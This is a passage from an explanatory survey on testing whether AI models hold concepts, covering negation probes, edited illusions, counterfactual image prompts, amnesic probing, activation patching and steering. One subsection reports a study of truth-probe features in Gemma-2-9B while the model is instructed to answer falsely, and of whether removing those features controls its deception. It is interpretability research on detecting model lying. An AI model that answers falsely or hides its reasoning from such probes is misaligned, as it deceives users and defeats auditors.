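Suppose "bird" scores 4 points higher than "dog" after "An animal that can fly is a" and 1 point higher after "An animal that cannot fly is a". The score for "dog" minus the score for "bird", *m*, then rises from −4 to −1. The model still answers "bird", so it fails on accuracy, but its scores moved in the right direction. The six models had accuracies of 45–58% and sensitivities of 95–98%. Negation usually shifted their margins in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer.

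### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

A researcher can also ask the model for a judgment, such as which word is most likely to follow "The keys to the cabinet". *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared such judgments with directly measured probabilities in three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 models. The tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and recognizing grammatical sentences.

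Measured probabilities nearly always did as well as or better than the models' judgments. The two agreed less as the question became less like ordinary next-word prediction. Models that did better than chance judged grammar more accurately when given both sentences of a minimal pair than when given only one.

When a model is asked about a sentence, its answer depends both on whether it follows the rule and on whether it can report on the sentence. Hu and Levy therefore conclude that a wrong judgment is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a rule. They tested old models, and newer ones may report better. But outside auditors still face this problem, because they often cannot see the probabilities a company's model assigns and can only ask it questions.

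### "Birds can" and "Birds cannot"

Negation tests showed early on how misleading a correct completion can be. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, took sentences that models completed with facts and inserted a negation, or put a distracting word in front. The larger BERT gave these completions for one sentence, with their log probabilities converted to approximate percentages:

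| Input | Three most probable words |
|---|---|
| Birds can ___ | fly 61%, sing 10%, talk 6% |
| Birds cannot ___ | fly 74%, sing 3%, speak 2% |
| Talk? Birds can ___ | talk 82%, fly 8%, speak 2% |

The first row alone suggests that BERT has learned what birds can do. If it had also learned what "cannot" means, the probability of "fly" would fall in the second row, but it rises by 13 points. In the third row, the answer changes from "fly" to "talk", a stray word in the prompt that a person would ignore. Word association explains all three rows, because "fly" is associated with "birds" with or without a negation, and "talk" has just appeared.

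The same distraction affected questions about subjects other than birds. Kassner and Schütze took questions BERT had answered correctly and put one of its lower-ranked wrong answers in front of each question. BERT then got more than half of them wrong in seven of eight question sets.

Ettinger's results were starker. Both versions of BERT always preferred the completion that made the sentence true for sentences like "A robin is a ___", but always preferred the one that made it false for sentences like "A robin is not a ___". Association also explained some of BERT's successes on longer passages. When Ettinger scrambled the words of the first sentence, BERT still got some items right, many of which contained giveaway words such as "checkmate" for "chess" and "touchdown" for "football".

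A model can also complete a sentence correctly because it has memorized the sentence. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on invented facts, half of them negated, so that someone who was "good" was also "not bad". The model correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only 20% of new ones that followed from the same facts. After further training to label sentences true or false, it labeled every new sentence correctly. So the model could learn this use of negation, but had not learned it by filling in words.

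### Newer models and negation

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built about 105,000 pairs of prompts such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They measured how often a model that had answered the plain version correctly changed its answer for the negated one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 60% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 48%. The six open models ranged from 29% to 63%. When models did change their answer, they usually chose something of the right kind, such as another city.

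Models repeated their original answer after a question was negated more often when they had been more confident in it. They also tended to favor one answer to negated questions of a given type. This tendency, an example of an answer prior, usually produces correct answers. For example, a model that answers "Paris" whenever a question contains "not" and "capital" will be right about every country except France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and question set, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also the one they favored for negated questions.

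Repeating the same answer to similar negated questions can inflate a model's score. In one experiment, Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B, an open Google model, on example answers to negated questions. It then changed its answer on 97% of new questions of the same type, up from 58% before training. But within each group of similar questions, a single answer now made up about 92% of its responses on average. When the original answer was also the most common answer to negated questions, the model changed its answer only 19% of the time, down from 34%.

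Other tests give a much better picture of current models. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles in which the answer depends on what "not" means. Suppose the rules are "E is true if F is not true" and "F is true if E is not true". Either E or F can be true, but not both. E counts as true if a statement has to hold in at least one consistent scenario, but not if it has to hold in all of them. Under a third reading, E is undefined.

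When the prompt specified the reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every puzzle in the main set correctly, across four readings and 120 sets of rules. Three smaller open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading.

Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer to about 40% of the everyday questions after they were negated, but made no errors on the formal puzzles. The puzzles stated what "not" meant, whereas "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question. A reader might take the "not" for a typo. Yoon and colleagues screened their questions for grammar and clarity but deliberately kept unnatural ones. Together, the results suggest that Claude can apply negation reliably when the task calls attention to it, but does not always apply it otherwise.

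### Why altered inputs are stronger evidence

As in the agreement test, if a model holds the concept, we can predict which edits to a question should change its answer and which should not. A model using a shortcut may answer one question correctly, but its answers are less likely to match the whole pattern. The capital questions show this for two possible shortcuts.

| Question | Correct answer | Shortcut: ignore "not" | Shortcut: say "Paris" after "not" |
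|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Spain? | Madrid | Madrid | Madrid |
| What is not the capital of Spain? | anything but Madrid | Madrid (wrong) | Paris |
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| What is not the capital of France? | anything but Paris | Paris (wrong) | Paris (wrong) |

The questions about Spain expose the first shortcut, but only the last question exposes the second. The test also needs edits that should not change the answer, such as replacing "capital" with "capital city". Otherwise, a model that changed its answer after every edit could pass.

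Choosing edits for which the concept and the suspected shortcut would lead to different answers matters more than having many edits. A shortcut with an even chance of matching each of five unrelated edits would match all five one time in 32, but edits are rarely unrelated. The "Paris" shortcut, for example, would pass hundreds of questions about countries other than France. The same reasoning applies to video predictors, which researchers can test by altering part of a frame.

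### Edited illusions

Visual illusions make good test items because models' training data probably describes the famous ones. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. Models often answer correctly that the two are equal. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers depend on the picture by editing 27 classic illusions so that the correct answer changed, for example by making one of the two central circles larger.

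The test also included control versions of the pictures, without the surrounding shapes that cause the illusion. For each picture, the model was asked separately whether the two targets were the same and whether they were different. It got credit only if both answers were right.

| Model | Original illusion | Edited illusion | Original control | Edited control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
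| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

All three models average about 48% across the original and edited illusions, which hides how the models differ. A program that answers "the same" for every illusion would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the edited ones, and GPT-5's results are close to that.

GPT-5 recognized about half of the differences in the controls, which leave out the surrounding shapes, so poor vision accounts for only part of its failure. Its score fell by 87 points from original to edited illusions but by 44 points from original to edited controls, a ratio of 1.97. Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 recalls the standard answer to a familiar illusion. Haiku, whose ratio is 0.23, did slightly better on the edited illusions than on the originals.

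Sun and colleagues then told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the targets carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's score rose by 64 points on the edited pictures, which they take as a sign that it can see the change, but fell by 84 points on the originals. A switch from usually answering "the same" to usually answering "different" would produce this pattern. If the instruction had led GPT-5 to judge the pictures accurately, it would have done well on both sets. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the same comparison can be used to test them.

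### Pictures of worlds with different rules

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to image generators, whose "completion" is a whole picture. Its benchmark, CF-World, has 1,092 scenarios based on school-level science and social studies, each with three prompts. The factual prompt follows real-world rules. The explicit counterfactual prompt changes a rule and describes the visible result, while the implicit one changes the rule and leaves the model to work out the result. For instance, if the changed rule were that gravity pulls left, the explicit prompt would add that a dropped ball moves left.

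Vision-language models scored the images from 0 to 1. With Gemini-3-Pro as the judge, some of the average scores were:

| Image generator | Factual | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev (open) | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image (open) | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

All 14 generators scored lower on both kinds of counterfactual prompt than on factual ones. Failing to work out the result cannot explain the drop from factual to explicit prompts, because explicit prompts describe the result. The further drop to implicit prompts is better evidence about reasoning. This drop is smaller for Nano Banana Pro than for the other three.

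The scoring rule exaggerates the drops somewhat. If a generator scored below 0.5 on the factual prompt, Lei and colleagues set its scores for the other two prompts in that scenario to zero. This prevents a generator that can't draw the ordinary scene from getting credit for a lucky counterfactual image. But it also lowers the counterfactual averages without lowering the factual one, especially for weaker generators.

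Two follow-up tests on ten open generators show that failures have several causes. In the first, Lei and colleagues replaced the names of objects or attributes in the explicit prompts with descriptions, in case a name evoked its usual appearance. Scores rose for every generator, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. In the second, they used simple symbolic scenes to test whether generators could follow a rule at all. FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 with real rules and 0.52 with altered ones, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 with both. In those scenes, the two generators followed familiar rules about as poorly as unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested only altered rules could have wrongly attributed their low scores to a habit of drawing the familiar world.

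### Defining a concept and applying it

People who can define a haiku can usually recognize one, so teachers accept a good definition as evidence of understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this inference may fail for models. It defines a "keystone" as a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only with the right interpretation of a concept. Keystones can be small because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will make the same mistake in every poem. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation.

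"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They were then asked to classify examples, write examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples to fit or violate the concept. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The reported failure rate for classification is 55%, but that rate is scaled so that 100% means guessing, and the models actually misclassified about 27% of the examples.

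GPT-4o once explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognized that it did not rhyme. To measure such contradictions, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then judge it in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. Because models of the same era differed this much, it is risky to apply the result to the models of late 2026.

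Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models can hold conflicting versions of a concept. They argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the errors the models made, and they support this with examples of those errors. In the rhyme example, GPT-4o could tell that the words did not rhyme, so another explanation is that it had some grasp of rhyme but failed to use it while writing. Either way, its correct definition was poor evidence that it could write a rhyming poem.

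### Why a wrong completion does not prove absence

A model can give a wrong answer for reasons that have little to do with the concept under test. It may produce a competing wording, such as "A daisy is a daisy". It may also have a label bias, which is a tendency to give one answer regardless of the question. In the illusion study, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" in 47% of cases, so many of its errors are little evidence of what it detected in the images. A test may also force an answer. Kassner and Schütze point out that BERT had no way to decline when completing "Birds cannot".

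Unclear instructions can make a reasonable answer look wrong. When Bao and colleagues did not say what "not" meant, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave matching answers on all 120 puzzles, which suggests that they interpret the word the same way by default. A researcher who intended a different reading would have marked many of those answers wrong.

An input may also be unlike anything in the training data. People seldom write "A hammer is not an insect", though it is true. When Ettinger used more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", the larger BERT preferred the true completion in all the negated cases, but it did so in none of the less natural ones. Ettinger suspects this is because BERT had seen more statements like the natural ones. The whole set had only 16 sentences, so the result shows that the kind of sentence matters, but not how much.

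Linguists distinguish competence, what a person knows about a language, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may make an agreement error without having forgotten the rule. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) and *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (Lampinen, 2023) argue that comparing people and machines fairly requires careful control of the conditions under which each performs. For example, giving practice questions to people but not to the model would be unfair.

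The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. People can correct a slip if they have more time, but a model's weights and the text so far determine its next-word probabilities, so Katzir attributes its errors to its competence. Hu and Levy reply that a model's probabilities for sentences could count as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance. They add that examples in the prompt, or room to reason before answering, can correct a model's errors.

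Their proposal works well for grammar but less well for negation. Zhou and colleagues found errors in the next-word scores themselves, along with clear signs that the models had processed "not". Disabling attention in the later layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to 64–69%, so the models' original scores had understated what the earlier layers computed.

The distinction can excuse any failure unless a researcher names the obstacle and tests whether removing it helps. Removing it must also improve performance on both items in a pair. GPT-5 did not meet this standard when given the instruction about illusions, because it improved on the edited pictures but worsened by a larger amount on the originals.

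### When a completion should count

A correct completion is good evidence that a model has a concept if the test meets four conditions.

1. The design excludes the suspected shortcut. The researcher should work out how the shortcut would score on the same items. Saying "Paris" after "not" gets three of the four capital questions right, so a score of 75% on them would show nothing.
2. Paired edits go both ways. Some edits should change the answer and others should not, and the model should get credit only for handling the whole set correctly. By this rule, GPT-5 could have passed at most 4.5% of the pairs of original and edited illusions.
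3. The items are new. Hu and Levy used sentences from news articles that appeared after their models' training data ended, and Bao and colleagues generate new puzzles by program. New wording is not enough if a memorized answer still fits.
4. The wording varies while the correct answer stays the same. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation appears as a prefix, such as "un-", or as the word "not". The three open models in Bao and colleagues' study were sensitive to the order of the rules in more than half of the reordered puzzles, although the order made no logical difference. Researchers also have to check that the rewordings are equivalent. Yoon and colleagues discarded 17% of their pairs, many of them because "never" adds a reference to time that "not" lacks.

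A wrong completion is evidence that the model lacks the concept only if the model can handle the unaltered version of the task, the instructions make the question unambiguous, and the scoring accepts every reasonable answer. The evidence is stronger if the model still makes the error when the question is reworded and when the answer options are reordered.

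## How can changing a model's internal states show whether it uses a concept?

An intervention can show that a model uses a concept, which a probe's score or a correct completion cannot. The researcher keeps the input the same, changes the activations while the model runs, and checks whether the output changes as expected if the model uses the concept.

Changing a model's internal states shows whether later computation depends on the information a probe found, and how the model reached its answer in a completion test. Researchers mostly do this by removing a direction from the activations, adding one, or copying activations from another input.

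### Removing a direction

A linear probe with weights *w* responds only to the part of an activation *h* that lies along *w*. Projection subtracts that part:

*h*′ = *h* − [(*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and a probe for grammatical number has *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = 0. The activation *h* for a plural noun is (1, 2), so *w* · *h* = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Since *w* · *w* = 1, projection subtracts 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76) from *h*.

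| Noun | Activation | Probe's score | After projection | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) | 0 |
| Singular | (1, −2) | −1.0 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |

The probe now gives both nouns a 50% chance of being plural. But the two activations still differ, so a new probe could separate them. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) trains a new probe after each projection and removes its direction too, until no linear classifier does better than guessing. In this example, a second projection would turn both activations into (0, 0), erasing everything else they contained.

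### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed one property at a time from the last layer and let BERT predict words from what remained. Any large change to the activations could make BERT's predictions worse, so as a control they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed. In their main experiment the words were visible rather than masked, and the intact model got 94% of them right.

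| Property removed | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
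| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's internal states hurt its predictions far more than removing random directions did. With the words masked, the errors were also the kind one would expect from losing that information. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns, and BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final".

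A probe could decode phrase boundaries from a later layer of BERT, but removing them there did not lower its accuracy on masked words, so BERT did not need them at that layer. It may need them earlier, since removing them from the middle layers did lower accuracy.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not track a property's importance for word prediction. The rank correlation between the two was close to zero (p = 0.87). But six properties are too few to rule out a relation, and the raw accuracies are hard to compare because some labels are easier to guess. The probe for named entities, for example, has the highest accuracy but beats guessing by only 7 points. Ranking the probes by their gain over guessing instead gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word accuracy. The result for phrase boundaries is therefore better evidence for the conclusion than the correlation.

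The size of the losses also depends on the removal method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. For grammatical relations, the control removed 779 random directions. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so this was enough to erase them completely, and the comparison provided no evidence about grammar.

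They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all others. *LEACE* (2023) introduced the other method, which removes all linear information about a property while disturbing the rest less. After they removed grammatical relations, BERT still got 79% of words right with mean projection and 87% with LEACE, compared with 94% after either random control. Targeted removal did more damage than random removal for all three properties, so BERT does use them, but much less heavily than one would infer from the original figure of 7.1%.

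### Removal can damage other features or miss copies

Random controls detect general damage but not damage to a feature correlated with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can put weight on such a feature even when the concept's own features would classify every example correctly. This happens if the correlated feature also predicts the label for the examples closest to the boundary, because using it widens the gap between the classes.

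Removing gender in an amnesic probing experiment can change a classifier's answers even if the classifier never used gender. In the projection example, suppose the first number records a person's profession and the second their gender, and the classifier judges profession only by whether the first number is positive. It gives (1, 2) and (1, −2) the same profession. A probe that detected only gender would have the weights (0, 1), but because profession and gender are correlated in the training data, the trained probe has the weights (0.6, 0.8). After projection, the first number is −0.32 for the first person and 1.6 for the second, so the classifier now gives them different professions.

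Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with real text. They trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words like "nobody" and "never". Repeated projection reduced this classifier to guessing whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the data used to remove the concept.

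Elazar and colleagues had tried to guard against this problem with another control. They gave BERT the correct labels alongside the altered activations and retrained its final prediction step. This restored most or all of the lost accuracy for every property except grammatical relations, where accuracy reached only 74%. They acknowledge that the labels may have let the model compensate for the loss of unrelated information.

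Removal can also be incomplete. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Projection removes only linear information, and later layers can rebuild a property from what is left. The model may therefore still be using a property even if removing it this way doesn't change the output.

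Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure in BERT. They changed BERT's representation of the subject's number at the masked verb and used separately trained probes to check the result. *Completeness* measures how close a check probe's probabilities come to the intended ones, which are 50–50 after the number is removed and 100% for the opposite number after it is switched. *Selectivity*, which is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name, is how little the check probe's reading of the attractor's number changes. Both measures range from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean gives an overall score.

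| Method, applied to the last layer | Completeness | Attractor left unchanged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear switch (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Nonlinear switch (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Removal (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Removal (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves the activation to the other side of the probes' decision boundaries, as Hao and Linzen did when they reversed BERT's verb choices. With AlterRep, BERT went from choosing the right verb 98.6% of the time to almost never choosing it. No method worked well in every layer, and nonlinear switches did better than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9.

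The low scores for removal may partly reflect how Canby and colleagues measured it. Every English noun in their sentences is singular or plural, so the check probes were never trained on activations without number and would not necessarily assign 50% probability to each option. Such activations are new to BERT too, which is a reason to prefer switching to removal. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies these measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M and reports perfect completeness for a new editing method, so incomplete edits are not inevitable.

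### Copying activations from another input

Activation patching takes the replacement from a real input, so the researcher does not have to invent one. Researchers use it in vision-language models as well as language models. For the subject's number, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and record the activation at a chosen layer and position.
2. Run it on "The key to the cabinets" and record the logit margin between "are" and "is".
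3. Run the second input again, but replace its activation at that layer and position with the recorded one, and let the later layers continue.
4. Compare the two margins.

If the margin turns from negative to positive, the copied activation carried something that affects the choice of verb. To test a single direction *v* of length 1, the researcher copies only the part along *v* from input A to input B:

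*h*_B′ = *h*_B + (*v* · *h*_A − *v* · *h*_B) *v*

With the numbers from the projection example, A is (1, 2), B is (1, −2) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The patch adds 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) to B, which gives (2.92, 0.56). This activation has the plural noun's score of 2.2 but keeps the singular noun's value in the direction at right angles to *v*.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a formal account of what a successful swap establishes in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) and *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm H that the network N might follow. Here, H has one internal variable S, the number of the subject, and outputs "are" if S is plural and "is" otherwise. The researcher then specifies which activations *h* in the network correspond to S, and makes the same swap in both systems. For a source input *a* and a base input *b*, the test is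 whether

H(*b*, with S set to its value for *a*) = N(*b*, with *h* set to its value for *a*)

*MIB* (2025) calls H an abstraction of the network if the two outputs match for every such swap. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which they match.

The two cabinet sentences are a useful test because they also distinguish between rival algorithms. After the swap, the subject algorithm predicts "are", while an algorithm that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would predict "is", since the nearest noun in the source sentence is "cabinet". *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* also identifies pairs for which the swap should change the answer, so that a network cannot score well if the swap has no effect on its output.

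*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) treats abstraction as a matter of degree. It uses distributed alignment search, which is trained to find the directions for which the results of swaps best match the algorithm's predictions. Even a score of 100% covers only the swaps tested, and it may support a trivial algorithm. For example, copying the whole last-layer activation at the prediction position from one input to another always transfers the answer. This fits the algorithm "return the other input's answer" but doesn't show how the network found that answer.

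### Can a swap work through an unused pathway?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a search for directions can find one that controls the output during a patch but plays no part in normal operation. They demonstrate this with a network that receives a number *x*, computes three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs

0 × (first value) + 2 × (second value) + 1 × (third value) = *x*

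Only the third value normally carries information to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Suppose a researcher patches the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two values, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the third value hasn't changed. Along this direction, the two inputs differ only in the disconnected first value, but the patch also changes the dormant second value, which affects the output.

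They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, which completes "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". To try to make the model prefer "John", they used distributed alignment search to find directions that encode which name came first, and patched them between sentences with the names in opposite orders. One direction was in the main activation after a layer, and another was inside that layer's MLP, the part that processes each position separately.

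| What they copied | Reduction in Mary's lead over John | Answers switched to John |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| A direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the main activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole MLP slightly increased Mary's lead, but copying one direction inside it nearly halved the lead. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output eliminated most of that effect. Such parts are common because the MLP's 3,072 internal values feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output.

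Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because they regard a switch rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything rather than a misleading success. They report rates of around 85% in their own work on another task. They also object to measuring how much the right name's lead shrinks. If its probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead would shrink by about half, but the model's behavior would not visibly change. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, and three parts that each had this much influence would together change it.

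Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for disconnected parts would reject a direction everyone accepts. In the three-value network, they remove the disconnected part of the third value's direction and calculate that a patch from 5 into 1 then yields only 1.8. But the patching formula requires rescaling the remaining direction to length 1, which they don't do. With rescaling, the output is 5. The combined direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also yields 5 under the corrected test, so this network cannot show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

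The two groups agree on most of the GPT-2 measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got switch rates of 70% in the main activation and 4% in the MLP. A researcher can therefore guard against the problem, whatever it is called, by requiring a high switch rate on new examples and checking that copying the whole component also has an effect. Wu and colleagues also use the point about new examples to criticize another of Makelov and colleagues' experiments, which fitted a direction to a single pair of facts.

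A patch can also fail even when the model uses the concept. Makelov and colleagues note that a feature may be present in more than one place, and normally inactive parts of a network can take over when another part changes.

### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model produces its output:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The researcher chooses *v*, often a probe's weights or the difference between two average activations, then increases α until the output changes. (In video models, researchers sometimes add random noise instead.) In the two-number example, setting α to 3.2 changes the singular noun's activation from (1, −2) to (2.92, 0.56), the same result as patching. Patching takes the size of the change from a real input, but in steering the researcher chooses it. Setting α to 20 would give (13, 14), an activation unlike either noun's.

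Steering along a direction can therefore produce a behavior without showing that the model ordinarily relies on that direction. The dormant value in Makelov and colleagues' network is the extreme case. It is 0 for every input, so it carries no information, but adding 2 to it changes the output from 1 to 5. To show that a model uses a direction, a researcher must also show that activations vary along it on ordinary inputs and that changes within that normal range affect the output.

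### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer?

Removing a probe's direction can change a model's behavior even if much of what the probe reads has little effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. The researchers broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a set of 16,384. Each feature has a fixed direction and a variable strength.

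The researchers ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in its strength would affect the logit margin between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers then subtracted sets of 16 features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
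|---|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score, given their strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features nearest the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features highest in the output ranking alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features nearest the probe's direction moved the probe's score three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Removing the nearest features also took away more of the activation, so the size of the disturbance does not explain why fewer answers changed. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so it had not simply broken down.

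The second row limits the conclusion because its features also came from the probe, yet removing them had almost as much effect as removing the whole direction. These features were chosen partly by how strongly each one was active. A probe can therefore help locate what a model uses, but a feature that points the same way as the probe may hardly ever be active. The output ranking was no better a guide on its own, since it measures only the effect of tiny changes.

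Removing the features also did not make the model honest. When the researchers removed the features that were high in both rankings and tested the model on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The removal mainly made the model say "False" more often, but an auditor who had seen only the 12.1% figure might have concluded that these features controlled deception. The study covers one layer of one model.

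Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a sharper separation in Gemma-2-2B when they traced which features contributed to a probe's toxicity score and which contributed to the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score cut it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the token. Removing those that contributed only to the token changed it every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. For truthfulness, removing the probe's features changed the token in 25% of cases, so the two sets of features were less independent.

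The 100% figure is partly a result of the design, because the researchers selected those features for their contribution to that token. The 0% figure is more informative, but it concerns only one token. A model that detects toxicity in a quotation may still continue with an ordinary word and use that information only later, for example in determining whether to repeat the quotation.

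## Can visual concepts be read out by altering what an image model must fill in?

Intervening on activations requires access to a model's internals. With a model that fills in missing parts of images or video, a researcher can instead edit the input and compare what the model fills in before and after. The most developed version of this method is counterfactual world modeling. In *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict video frames without labels. They used small edits to obtain optical flow (how far and in which direction each visible point moves between frames), the outlines of objects, and relative depth.

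### A mask that separates appearance from motion

The network is trained on pairs of video frames a fraction of a second apart, each divided into small square patches. It gets every patch of the first frame but only about 1% of the patches in the second, and has to predict the missing pixels.

Eight patches of the second frame show too little of a galloping horse for the network to draw it, so the network has to get the horse's appearance from the first frame and use the patches to tell where the horse goes next. To predict well, it must work out which part of the first frame each patch came from, how far that part has moved, and which other pixels move with it. This is nearly enough to predict the whole second frame, because the frames are only about a quarter of a second apart and the second consists mostly of large pieces of the first, slightly moved. If the network saw most of the second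 frame, it could fill in the gaps by extending nearby colors and textures, without having to separate appearance from motion.

Bear and colleagues checked the result by revealing patches of a real second frame one at a time. In a clip of a horse and rider, the first patch made the predicted background shift with the camera, the second put the horse and rider in place, and later ones corrected details such as the position of the legs. The horse's appearance became sharper but otherwise hardly changed. This outcome depends on the network learning a general solution, which the mask does not guarantee.

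### Optical flow from a marker

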